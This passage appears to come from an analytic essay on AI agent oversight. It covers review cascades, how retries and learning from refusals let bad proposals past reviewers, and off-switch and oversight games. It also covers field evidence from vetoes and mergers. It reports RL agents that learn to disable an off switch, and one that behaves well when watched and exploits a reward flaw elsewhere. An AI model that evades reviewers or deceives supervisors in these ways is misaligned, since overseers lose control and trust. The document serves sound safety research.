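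Correlation between checks matters more as stages are added, because the bad proposals that reach a late stage have already passed the earlier ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving each bad proposal its own probability of passing any one check. In one example, each check alone would miss 30% of errors, and the correlation between the checks' decisions is 0.3. The second check then misses 51% of the errors that passed the first, and the third misses 62% of those that passed both. About 5% of the original errors survive five checks, compared with 0.24% if the checks were independent. If there are also errors that every check misses, adding checks cannot reduce the overall miss rate below the share of such errors. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but anyone can estimate the correlation by running a reviewer twice on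 the same bad proposals.

### Cascades

In a cascade, each stage passes only some proposals to the next, and the designer chooses which. Suppose the first stage has error rates m₁ and f₁, and the second stage has error rates m₂ and f₂ on the proposals it receives.

If the second stage re-examines only what the first flagged, the first stage's approvals are final. A good proposal fails only if both stages reject it. A bad one passes if the first stage misses it, or if the first stage flags it and the second releases it:

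miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂, false rejection rate = f₁f₂

This cascade lowers false rejections, but it can raise misses and cannot lower them. Even a perfect second stage leaves the miss rate at m₁, because it never receives the proposals that the first stage wrongly approved.

If the second stage re-examines only what the first approved, the first stage's refusals are final:

miss rate = m₁m₂, false rejection rate = f₁ + (1 − f₁)f₂

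Adding a second stage reduces misses and can only increase false rejections. These formulas hold even when the two stages make similar mistakes, as long as m₂ and f₂ are the second stage's error rates on the proposals that reach it.

Re-examining flagged proposals makes sense when the first stage is fast and strict. Suppose the first stage misses 5% of bad proposals and flags 30% of good ones, and the second stage misses 20% of the bad proposals it receives and rejects 10% of the good ones. The cascade then has a miss rate of 24% and a false rejection rate of 3%. If the second stage had the same error rates on all proposals, using it alone would give a miss rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%. The cascade misses slightly more bad proposals, but it blocks far fewer good ones and sends only 31% of the traffic to the slower reviewer. Anthropic's two-step reviewer is a cascade of this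 kind.

Reviewing approved proposals a second time takes more work when most proposals are good, because nearly all of them go through both stages. A developer can reduce this work by giving a second review only to approved actions that could do serious damage, but the first stage's mistaken approvals of other actions will then go uncorrected.

### Trying again

An agent that may resubmit after a refusal gets an any-may-approve structure from a single reviewer, because one approval in any round is enough. A bad proposal fails t independent attempts with probability (1 − m)ᵗ, so

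probability that it passes within t attempts = 1 − (1 − m)ᵗ

With a miss rate of 0.2, it passes within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, and within ten with probability 0.89.

Retries also let good proposals through after a mistaken refusal, but nearly all of that benefit comes early. With a false rejection rate of 0.1, the second attempt wins approval for 90% of the good proposals that the reviewer refused the first time. After three refusals, only about 10 of the original 9,900 good proposals would still be unapproved, along with 51 of the 100 bad ones. A proposal refused three times would therefore have an 84% chance of being bad, up from 1% at the start. This is one reason for systems to limit retries or call in a person after a few refusals. A limit on consecutive refusals isn't enough by itself, because an agent may get harmless proposals approved between its attempts,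 which resets the count. A cap on total refusals is therefore useful as well.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A program that applies fixed rules gives an identical command the same answer every time, so if the agent only resubmits the same command, 20% of bad proposals pass however many attempts it makes. A language model's decisions can vary between attempts, but the same misleading feature is present each time. In Han's model with a correlation of 0.5, the probability that a bad proposal passes within three attempts falls from 0.49 to 0.33. Refusals are also weaker evidence that a proposal is bad. After three refusals, the chance that the proposal is bad is only 15%, because the reviewer keeps refusing some good proposals for the same mistaken reason.

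Rewording the proposal does not necessarily make the decisions independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a training method in which a model makes several attempts at one task and a verifier scores them all. It reports that a single verifier's errors are correlated across those attempts, a problem that a vote among more verifiers would not solve. However, the study did not fully separate the effect of task difficulty from the verifier's own tendencies.

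An agent that learns from refusals can also get a bad proposal approved more often than it would if its attempts were independent. If feedback raises the proposal's chance of passing from 0.2 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the second and 0.4 on the third, it passes within three attempts with probability 0.66. To find out how much protection a retry limit gives, developers would need to measure whole sequences of attempts, because the miss rate on first attempts could lead them to overestimate or underestimate that protection.

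### Why a reviewer may not check

Sah and Stiglitz treat each reviewer's error rates as fixed, but when finding errors takes effort, those rates depend partly on how hard the reviewer chooses to work. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A reviewer who can refuse any proposal but knows nothing about the proposals has only formal authority.

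In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. The agent learns the payoffs with probability e and the principal with probability E, and each can raise this probability through costly effort. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. An uninformed one accepts what the agent proposes, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. She works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it gains her:

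(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of effort

Suppose that B is 1, the agent is always informed, and the principal's effort costs E²/2, so its marginal cost is E. She learns the payoffs half the time when α is 0.5, but only 10% of the time when α is 0.9. Otherwise, she approves whatever the agent proposes. She gains little from checking when the agent usually proposes something she would like anyway, so checking less isn't negligence.

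The principal's approval depends on the agent's proposal being better than doing nothing, on average. If 1% of proposals are bad, approving without checking is better than refusing without checking unless a bad proposal does more than 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. The principal has less reason to check under veto-only review than in this model, because in the model she can substitute her own project if she is informed.

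Adding reviewers can weaken checking. Aghion and Tirole consider several principals who share the returns equally, all of whom benefit if any one of them becomes informed. In the example with α at 0.5, and with the agent's behaviour held fixed, a single principal becomes informed with probability 0.5. With two, each does so with probability only 0.2, and the probability that at least one is informed falls to 0.36, because each has half as much at stake and may benefit from the other's work without doing any. If each instead bore the full consequences, each would become informed with probability 1/3, and at least one would be informed with probability 0.56. So the loss in this example comes from dividing responsibility. The result can change with how burdensome effort is, and Aghion and Tirole note that more principals improve checking if each finds a little effort easy and a lot of effort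 very hard.

A person who oversees several agents also has limited attention for each. If the burden of checking depends on the total effort across agents, as in Aghion and Tirole's extension to many subordinates, the principal in the example who checks a single agent half the time would check each of ten agents only 5% of the time. The developer who pays for a software reviewer faces a similar choice about how much it should read and how long it should reason, even though the software doesn't try to avoid work. If two teams each run a reviewer, either team may spend less on its own because it relies on the other's.

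### When another stage is worth its delay

Suppose that a share q of the proposals reaching a new stage are bad, and that the stage has error rates m and f on them. Let L be the harm from carrying out a bad proposal, G the value lost by blocking a good one, and c the cost of each review, including the wait. If everyone has to approve, the new stage is worth adding when

q(1 − m)L > (1 − q)fG + c

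Each stage removes many of the bad proposals, so q, the share of proposals that are bad, falls from one stage to the next. In the running example, with independent errors and a review that costs 5% of a good proposal's value, the first stage is worthwhile if letting a bad proposal through does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one. This threshold rises to 84 times for the second stage and 376 for the third. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second stage's threshold is 112 instead of 84, because the stage catches only 8 more bad proposals instead of 16 but costs as much to run. Blocking a good proposal does less harm if the agent can easily revise it, which makes an extra stage easier to justify.

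An extra review stage can make the approved proposals worse on average. Han points out that the stage increases the share of good proposals only if it approves a larger fraction of the good proposals it receives than of the bad ones. A reviewer that does well on unscreened proposals can fail to meet this condition when earlier stages have let through only the most convincing errors.

Delay matters most when a proposal soon loses its value. In Aghion and Tirole's model of urgent decisions, a principal postpones a project while she investigates it, and if she learns nothing in time, she approves it anyway. Suppose she initially has a 20% chance per hour of finding out what she needs, and the agent's project is worth half as much to her on average as her own choice. If we ignore discounting, investigating is worthwhile only if the project's benefits would last more than five hours. A slow second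 review might do more harm than it prevents in the case of the failing server, but the delay does almost no harm in the case of the old branches.

Han concludes that once reviewers share many errors, developers gain more from a different source of evidence than from another check of the same kind. Using a different model may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of smaller open-weight models, but the smaller models were wrong on about a third of the pairs. A reviewer that was wrong that often would block many good proposals if its refusal were final. Running a proposed repair on a copy of the server could reveal a fault that every reviewer would miss by reading the command, and this test need not block repairs that work.

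## Theory: when a learning agent accepts review and when it avoids it

In the models so far, every proposal reaches the reviewer. But an AI agent may be able to act without asking, or to disable whatever lets a person stop it. Computer scientists have modelled when an agent would gain from avoiding review, and which training methods would teach it to do so.

### Deferring when unsure

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that can take an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human reviewer either allows the action or switches the agent off. The action is worth U to the reviewer, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The agent's only aim is to maximize value for the reviewer, but she knows U and it doesn't.

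Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average. If the agent defers to a reviewer who never errs, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the average is 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

and this is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. When the stakes are equal on both sides, an agent that leans towards acting should defer whenever the reviewer is less likely than the agent to be wrong.

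| Agent's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect reviewer | Deferring pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a reviewer who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the reviewer's decision, so it gains nothing by deferring and should do so only if the reviewer never errs.

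A single error rate hides the difference between misses and false rejections. If p is the probability that the action is good, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate, deferring pays when

(1 − p)(1 − m) > p × f

This is the same as the earlier condition for adding a review stage when the stakes are equal and review has no overhead. An agent with accurate beliefs and exactly the reviewer's aims therefore seeks review when a developer would want it to. If the agent is 99% sure of its action and the reviewer has the error rates Anthropic measured, 17% and 0.4%, the agent should still defer, but it gains only 0.04 on an action worth 10. It would do better to act alone if the delay reduced the action's value by more than about 0.4%.

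The reviewer's decision also has to depend on the merits of the action. If she approved half of all proposals at random, deferring in the first example would yield 1, less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They also model a reviewer who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable reviewer. With β at 10, she is wrong about 27% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 48% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. An agent that was 60% sure that an action was good would defer to her on the larger action but not on the smaller one. If her error rate were the same at all stakes, the agent would treat both actions the same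 way.

These results depend heavily on what the agent wants and believes. It has to care about the reviewer's interests, be unsure what they are, and treat a refusal as evidence about them. Its uncertainty also has to be accurate. If the agent thought the action in the first example was 99% likely to be good, it would bypass a reviewer who errs 10% of the time and get 2 on average, instead of the 5 it would get by deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that an agent that is very unsure has a strong incentive to keep asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

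Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that if an agent expects no override ever to correct its goal or its mistakes, the chance of an override is purely a disadvantage for almost any goal that takes time to achieve. This claim is nearly true by definition, and it does not establish whether any real agent has such expectations.

### What learning algorithms do with an override

The off-switch game models what an agent should do given its beliefs. A developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) wants to know instead what the agent will learn if a supervisor sometimes overrides it during training. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this depends on the learning algorithm.

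Most theory of reinforcement learning uses a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Langlois and Everitt add a rule that determines which action is executed, given the state and the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions). The rule may replace a dangerous action with a safe one, or end the task. It can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who tests the agent elsewhere before letting it proceed. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

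An agent could avoid overrides in two ways. It could steer towards states where the supervisor has less control, for example by disabling its off switch. Or it could change its policy so that the supervisor lets it proceed, either by choosing acceptable actions or by only appearing harmless.

Three of the four algorithms they study keep an estimate of how much total reward follows from each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the executed action towards the reward it just received plus a discounted value for the next state. The algorithms differ in how they calculate that value:

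| Algorithm | Value it assigns to the next state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The estimate for the best action there |
| Virtual Sarsa | The estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | The estimate for the action that was executed there |

When a supervisor overrides the agent in the next state, Q-learning still values that state as if the agent could choose any action there. Virtual Sarsa does the same once its policy has settled on the best action. Both therefore converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so states where overrides reduce reward lose value and the agent learns to avoid them.

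None of the three algorithms learns that its current choice will trigger an override, because each credits the reward to the executed action rather than the action the agent chose. If the agent tries to exploit a flaw and the supervisor makes it abort, the loss lowers the estimated value of aborting and leaves the estimated value of exploiting unchanged.

The fourth algorithm, a form of evolution strategies, tests whole policies and favours those with higher total reward, without keeping such estimates. Any way of avoiding an override that would reduce reward raises this total, so the algorithm can learn all of them.

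Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small simulated environment. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which earns −3.

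| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | What it does in the simulation | What it tries in reality | Reward where it chose to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that completed the task in both places would have earned 2 in reality. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well where the supervisor looked and exploiting the flaw elsewhere. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt say they are arguably the most preferable, because the supervisor catches them every time and can see that the reward is flawed. A low refusal rate would have been a bad sign here,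 since the only agent the supervisor never stopped had learned to deceive the supervisor.

An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions also ignores the effects of damage to itself. In a second environment, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa usually left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can sometimes get an algorithm to account for the whisky while still ignoring overrides, by recording the whisky's effect as part of the environment.

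Their convergence proofs also assume that the agent executes every action in every state repeatedly during training. A reviewer who always refuses some action violates this assumption, because the agent never observes the reward that action would have earned. The agent may keep proposing the action or never propose it, depending on its initial estimate of the action's value.

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which the simulations did not include. These methods make a model's choices more likely when high reward follows them. If a reviewer refuses a model's proposal and the task then fails, the method makes that proposal less likely, even though the proposed action was never executed. The Q-learning result is therefore not reassuring about models trained this way.

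 Whether they avoid review should depend on whether refusals cost them reward, which is a matter for experiments.

Langlois and Everitt use causal diagrams to classify the ways of avoiding an override. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, redrew the diagram. The original could suggest that the agent sees the result of an override before it decides. In the new version, the agent sees only the state, and its policy adapts to the supervisor's general behaviour. Kenton and colleagues also warn that such diagrams give reliable conclusions about incentives only if the other parts of the system don't adapt. A reviewer that developers retrain on the agent's past proposals would break this condition. These criticisms don't affect the proofs about the update rules and the simulations, which don't rely on the diagrams.

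### Learning when to ask

In those simulations, an override reduces the agent's reward. If overrides instead save it from penalties, the same kind of training can teach it to seek them. Overman and Bayati (2025) study such an agent in *The Oversight Game*. They leave a trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides, at each step, whether to "play" (carry out the agent's next action) or "ask". At the same moment, a human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee".

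| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human may keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the human cannot override an agent that chooses to play, even if she has chosen to oversee. They designed it this way to study what makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to. In the coding tools described earlier, the developer sets rules for which actions need approval. In this game the agent decides, so any protection depends on its willingness to ask.

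Overman and Bayati's main results concern potential games, in which a single function, the potential, captures both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected value changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The human's value therefore equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. They add the ask-burden assumption, that this remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means that being asked gives the human no benefit beyond any change in the potential.

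Their first theorem is that, under these two conditions, if playing instead of asking in some state leaves the agent no worse off, it leaves the human no worse off either. For example, if the agent gains 3 by playing, the potential rises by 3, and the human gains at least 3 because her remainder doesn't fall. But if she valued being asked, say because the requests kept her informed about the project, her remainder might fall by 5 and she would lose 2 overall.

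The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The theorem is then trivial, because anything that helps one helps the other equally. The hard part is making sure the agent has that reward.

Overman and Bayati also relax the assumption of identical rewards. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the agent reduces the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, this bound is 40. In their first experiment, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for a safety violation, so even a small difference in rewards permits a loss almost as large as the penalty for a violation.

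The second theorem uses a shared reward with separate penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. Suppose at least one pair of policies prevents all unsafe actions. Among all such pairs, the one with the lowest expected penalty for asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, in the sense that neither player can reduce this penalty by changing only its own policy without making an unsafe action possible.

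This does not mean that the players will find it. Take a single state where the agent's action is unsafe and the human would replace it with a safe one. With the penalties from the first experiment, and ignoring later steps, both players receive:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing together is by far the best outcome. But asking only lowers the payoff if the human always trusts, as does overseeing if the agent always plays, so playing and trusting is also an equilibrium, even though it lets the unsafe action through. The agent gains by asking only if the chance that the human oversees, multiplied by the penalty for a violation, exceeds the payoff lost by asking. With a penalty of 50, a 0.2% chance is enough, so players who start by choosing at random should learn to cooperate. With a penalty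 of 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 20%.

Another theorem bounds how much oversight can reduce performance on the original task. If each correction lowers performance by at most ε compared with letting the agent continue, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). This assumes that the human can substitute an action that is nearly as good. As Overman and Bayati note, the bound fails if oversight shuts the agent down, unless shutting down is itself nearly as good, so it gives little assurance about veto-only review.

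### Two experiments with the Oversight Game

In the first experiment, an agent learns to cross a 10 by 12 grid, and Overman and Bayati then put three regions of lava in its path. Its original policy takes it straight through all of them. The simulated human can recognise immediate danger but doesn't know the way to the goal, so when she oversees, she picks a safe action at random. The agent and the simulated human learn separately from a shared reward.

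Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time at the end, mostly near the lava. The agent still reached its goal. A reviewer who knows less than the agent about the task can therefore still help, as long as she can recognise danger and choose a safe action.

The second experiment uses tasks for AI assistants with tools such as email and payment services. Some requests leave out important details, such as one asking the assistant to place a user's first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Overman and Bayati turned 144 such scenarios into small decision problems, with an average of two or three risky points per problem, and used 114 for training and 30 for testing. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the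 "human". Each learned from the shared reward without communicating with the other.

Over ten training runs, the average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4.

| | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky points | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe points | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The averages hide some variation. In one run, the agent asked at 19.3% of safe points. Even so, both models learned to tell risky points from safe ones in scenarios they had not seen. The experiment is much less informative about how well a reviewer would catch a bad action, because it was designed so that the step was always safe when the agent asked and the reviewer oversaw. A real person could approve the wrong trade after the agent asked, or stop reading the requests.

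### When the reviewer ignores the request

In the Oversight Game, both players know the relevant facts. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops this assumption. Only the human knows how much she values each possible outcome, and only the agent knows how likely its action is to lead to each one. They still share a reward, and she still cannot stop an agent that plays.

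In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. Given the operator's values, the retrieval is worth −840 if the shelf is damaged and +430 if it is sound. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so she expects the retrieval to be worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would approve it. Asking costs 100. If the operator doesn't treat the request as a warning, asking changes nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the load falls. Both sides want to prevent this, and the robot has the information to do so.

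The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger. The operator can then infer from a request that the shelf is damaged, and she stops the retrieval. The robot doesn't know whether she minds the damage enough to stop the retrieval, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 100/840, or about 12%. That threshold doesn't depend on how common damaged shelves are. Without the shared understanding, she oversees only if she already thinks the chance of damage is above 34%.

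Such requests are informative because the robot makes them selectively. If it had to ask about every retrieval, the operator would learn nothing about the shelf from a request, and she would approve them all. A rule that sends every action to a person can therefore remove a useful warning, unless the agent can mark risky proposals in some other way. Whether people respond to requests in this way is an empirical question. The argument also depends on the shared reward, because an agent whose reward favored the retrieval regardless would have no reason to warn her.

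Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn in two ways. She may become more suspicious after seeing accidents in which loads fall. Or the robot can ask even though she will ignore it the first time, so that she knows to stop it in later rounds. Tong finds that asking is better than never asking if the chance that she minds is above the 12% threshold divided by the discount factor, which is about 13% for a discount factor of 0.9. The best combination of the two remains an open problem.

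### A reviewer that calculates the risk

All these models depend in some way on what the agent wants or learns. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail program that would reject dangerous actions whatever the agent's motives. The program estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

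The program starts with many theories of how the world works and gives each one a prior probability. Each theory predicts what the program will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. As observations arrive, the program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If it then averages the theories' predictions of harm, the result can be low even when a plausible theory predicts disaster.

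A safer estimate comes from a fact about Bayesian updating. If one of the theories is true, its probability is unlikely ever to fall far below where it started: the chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always remains among those above that cutoff, and

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory above the cutoff

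Suppose the true theory has a prior of at least 10% and δ is 5%, which puts the cutoff at 0.5%. Under one theory, which now has a probability of 99%, an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Under another, which has a probability of 1%, the chance is 90%. The average is about 1%, so a guardrail that used it with a threshold of 5% would approve the action. The bound is 90%, so a guardrail that used it would reject the action.

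The bound covers every action at once, because it depends only on the true theory staying above the cutoff. An agent would therefore gain nothing by searching through thousands of proposals for one that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe. None of the earlier models offers comparable protection against a strategic proposer.

The assumptions are demanding. The true theory must be among those the program considers, and the designer needs a lower limit on its prior probability. The definition of harm must cover what people care about. The guardrail may also reject too many actions. With a million equally likely theories and the same δ, the cutoff is 0.00000005, so a very improbable theory can still block an action. More observations help only if they distinguish the theories, and a theory that differs from the others only in predicting a rare disaster may take a long time to rule out.

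Computing the bound is harder still. The program would have to compare every theory with all the evidence, then find the most pessimistic one above the cutoff. For theories rich enough to describe a software project or a company, nobody can do this exactly. A developer could train a neural network to approximate the answer, but the guarantee would no longer hold. A search for proposals with low estimated harm would also tend to find the cases where the network underestimates the harm. Langlois and Everitt cite a similar experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which the agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

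## Field evidence from legislatures, referendums and merger control

In the economic models, a veto works mainly because proposers expect some proposals to be rejected and change them in advance. Researchers have tried to find out whether school officials, members of Congress and merging companies do this, but it is difficult mainly because proposals that are never made leave no record.

Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that US presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. The rate could be low because Congress dropped or rewrote whatever the president disliked, because presidents signed bills without much scrutiny, or because the two sides mostly agreed. High approval rates for coding agents are ambiguous in the same way.

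The direct test of how much a veto changes legislation in advance would compare US presidents with and without one, but every US president has had a veto. Cameron calls the changes that Congress makes in advance "anticipation effects" and considers their overall size an open question. Competition authorities have a similar problem. *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2008) quotes the US Department of Justice, which told Congress in 2001 that it believed the deterrent effects of its enforcement were very large but could not measure them. A survey-based estimate on VoxEU, an economics site, is that each action by the Dutch competition authority affected 7.5 potential mergers, but this depends on what people say about deals that never happened.

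Other researchers have looked for signs of anticipation in observable data, such as the size of a budget, the text of a bill or the number of mergers firms propose.

### School budgets in Oregon

If voters in an Oregon school district rejected a budget, spending reverted to a default level that differed between districts and was often too low to run the schools. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for 1971–72. Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts that officials will exploit a bad default by proposing larger budgets where rejection would close the schools.

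Ladha and colleagues estimated that this threat took effect when the default was below about $211 per student. Districts just below that level proposed 14% more per student than districts just above it, after adjustment for income, the local cost of school taxes and family size. The standard error implies a range of about 4% to 25%. Above the threshold, a 10% higher default was associated with proposals nearly 2% higher. The simplest model predicts the opposite, though a version with uncertain turnout is consistent with either direction. The evidence therefore supports an effect from the threat of closure more strongly than a steady relation between defaults and budgets.

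Officials also benefited because voters didn't know about state aid. A district kept this aid, about $229 per student on average, even if voters rejected the budget, but voters behaved as if it didn't exist. If they had known about it, nearly all would have seen their district as above the threshold. So the proposer's advantage depends on what the reviewer believes will happen after a refusal, which may be worse than what would actually happen.

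Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first vote. Officials could try again, and theory predicts that they would start high and then lower their proposals. But 16 of the 42 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973 per student. All 111 districts eventually passed a budget, 25 of them on the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that supporters turned out in greater numbers in later votes, or that opponents changed their minds as closure became more likely. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second vote after more women with school-age children took part.

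Officials may have been proposing what the typical voter wanted rather than exploiting voters. Districts with low defaults might have wanted better schools for reasons that the adjustments missed. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that both kinds of official exist. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts for 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986, also finds that large districts used low defaults to get more spending than voters wanted.

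A change in Oregon's law provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat. Permanent differences between districts can't easily explain a change over time, although other things may have changed in the same years. Romer and Rosenthal were also testing their own theory, as in most of this work.

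### Veto threats in Congress

Presidents often announce that they will veto a bill unless Congress changes it. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, studied what happened after these threats. From 2,284 bills of at least ordinary importance that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, they took all 162 that the president vetoed and a random sample of 281 that he signed. They excluded bills that Congress passed again after a veto. For each of the 106 bills that drew a threat, at least two people judged whether Congress had changed the bill afterward to meet the president's objections.

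| What Congress did after the threat | President signed | President vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no concession | 0 | 33 |
| Met some of his objections | 27 | 36 |
| Met all of them | 10 | 0 |

Congress made some concession on 73 of the 106 bills, or 69%. This understates how often threats worked, because the sample includes every veto but only a fraction of the signed bills. If we correct for this with Cameron and colleagues' weights, the share rises to about 90%. That figure is rough, because 11 signed bills carry more than half the weight.

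Cameron and colleagues estimate that presidents signed 53% of the bills they had threatened to veto after Congress had met only some of their objections. They conclude that most threats signal what the president might accept, as in Matthews's model, and that few are binding commitments. A reviewer can therefore influence proposals without carrying out every threat.

It is harder to show that the threats caused the concessions. Bills change in Congress for many reasons, and a president may object to a provision that would have been dropped anyway. The coders checked that each change came after the threat and addressed an objection, but bills that drew no threat have no list of objections to compare their changes with.

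The study also leaves out bills that never passed, where deterrence might have been strongest. Later figures in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* cover bills to authorise government programmes between 1985 and 2016. Of the 844 that drew veto threats, over three-quarters failed to pass, compared with 58% of unthreatened bills that had passed one chamber. Some of the difference may reflect deterrence, but presidents also tend to threaten the most contentious bills, which are more likely to fail anyway.

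Sometimes Congress wants a veto and writes a bill it expects the president to refuse. Cameron describes "blame game" bills, which the opposition passes shortly before an election to make the president look extreme. Five of the 33 bills on which Congress ignored a veto threat fit this pattern closely. Cameron cites Groseclose and McCarty, who found that major vetoes reduced presidents' approval ratings when the other party controlled Congress.

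Congress can also disregard the president's opinion of a bill if two-thirds of both chambers support it, which is enough to override a veto. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2017), the share of significant bills passing with such majorities rose to about 30% a year, with a peak after the 1994 election. Sponsors may have to moderate a bill to win those votes, but they do so to satisfy other members of Congress rather than the president.

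Actual refusals seem to change bills more than they changed school budgets. Cameron finds that when Congress passes a bill again after a veto, the new version has often moved substantially towards the president's position. He infers this from which members vote for each version. But Congress usually tries again only with its most important bills, so these cases may be unusual.

### Blocked mergers and negotiated ones

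A competition authority can block a merger or negotiate a settlement, approving it on conditions such as the sale of part of the business. Seldeslachts and colleagues asked which kind of decision discouraged later proposals. They collected annual figures for 1992 to 2005 from 28 authorities. On average, an authority received 389 merger proposals a year, blocked about two and settled about six. They then estimated how the number of proposals changed after a rise in each kind of decision, allowing for recent merger activity, economic growth, the stock market and changes in the rules.

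Seldeslachts and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in blocked mergers reduced proposals in the following year by 1.3% to 1.8%, depending on the statistical method. These estimates are imprecise, and the lowest is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a 2.5% fall. The researchers also estimate that each extra blocked merger leads to at least 43 fewer proposals, but this can't hold everywhere, since four of the authorities received fewer than 43 a year on average. Settlements had no detectable deterrent effect. If anything, proposals increased after them, though the increase was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the analysis.

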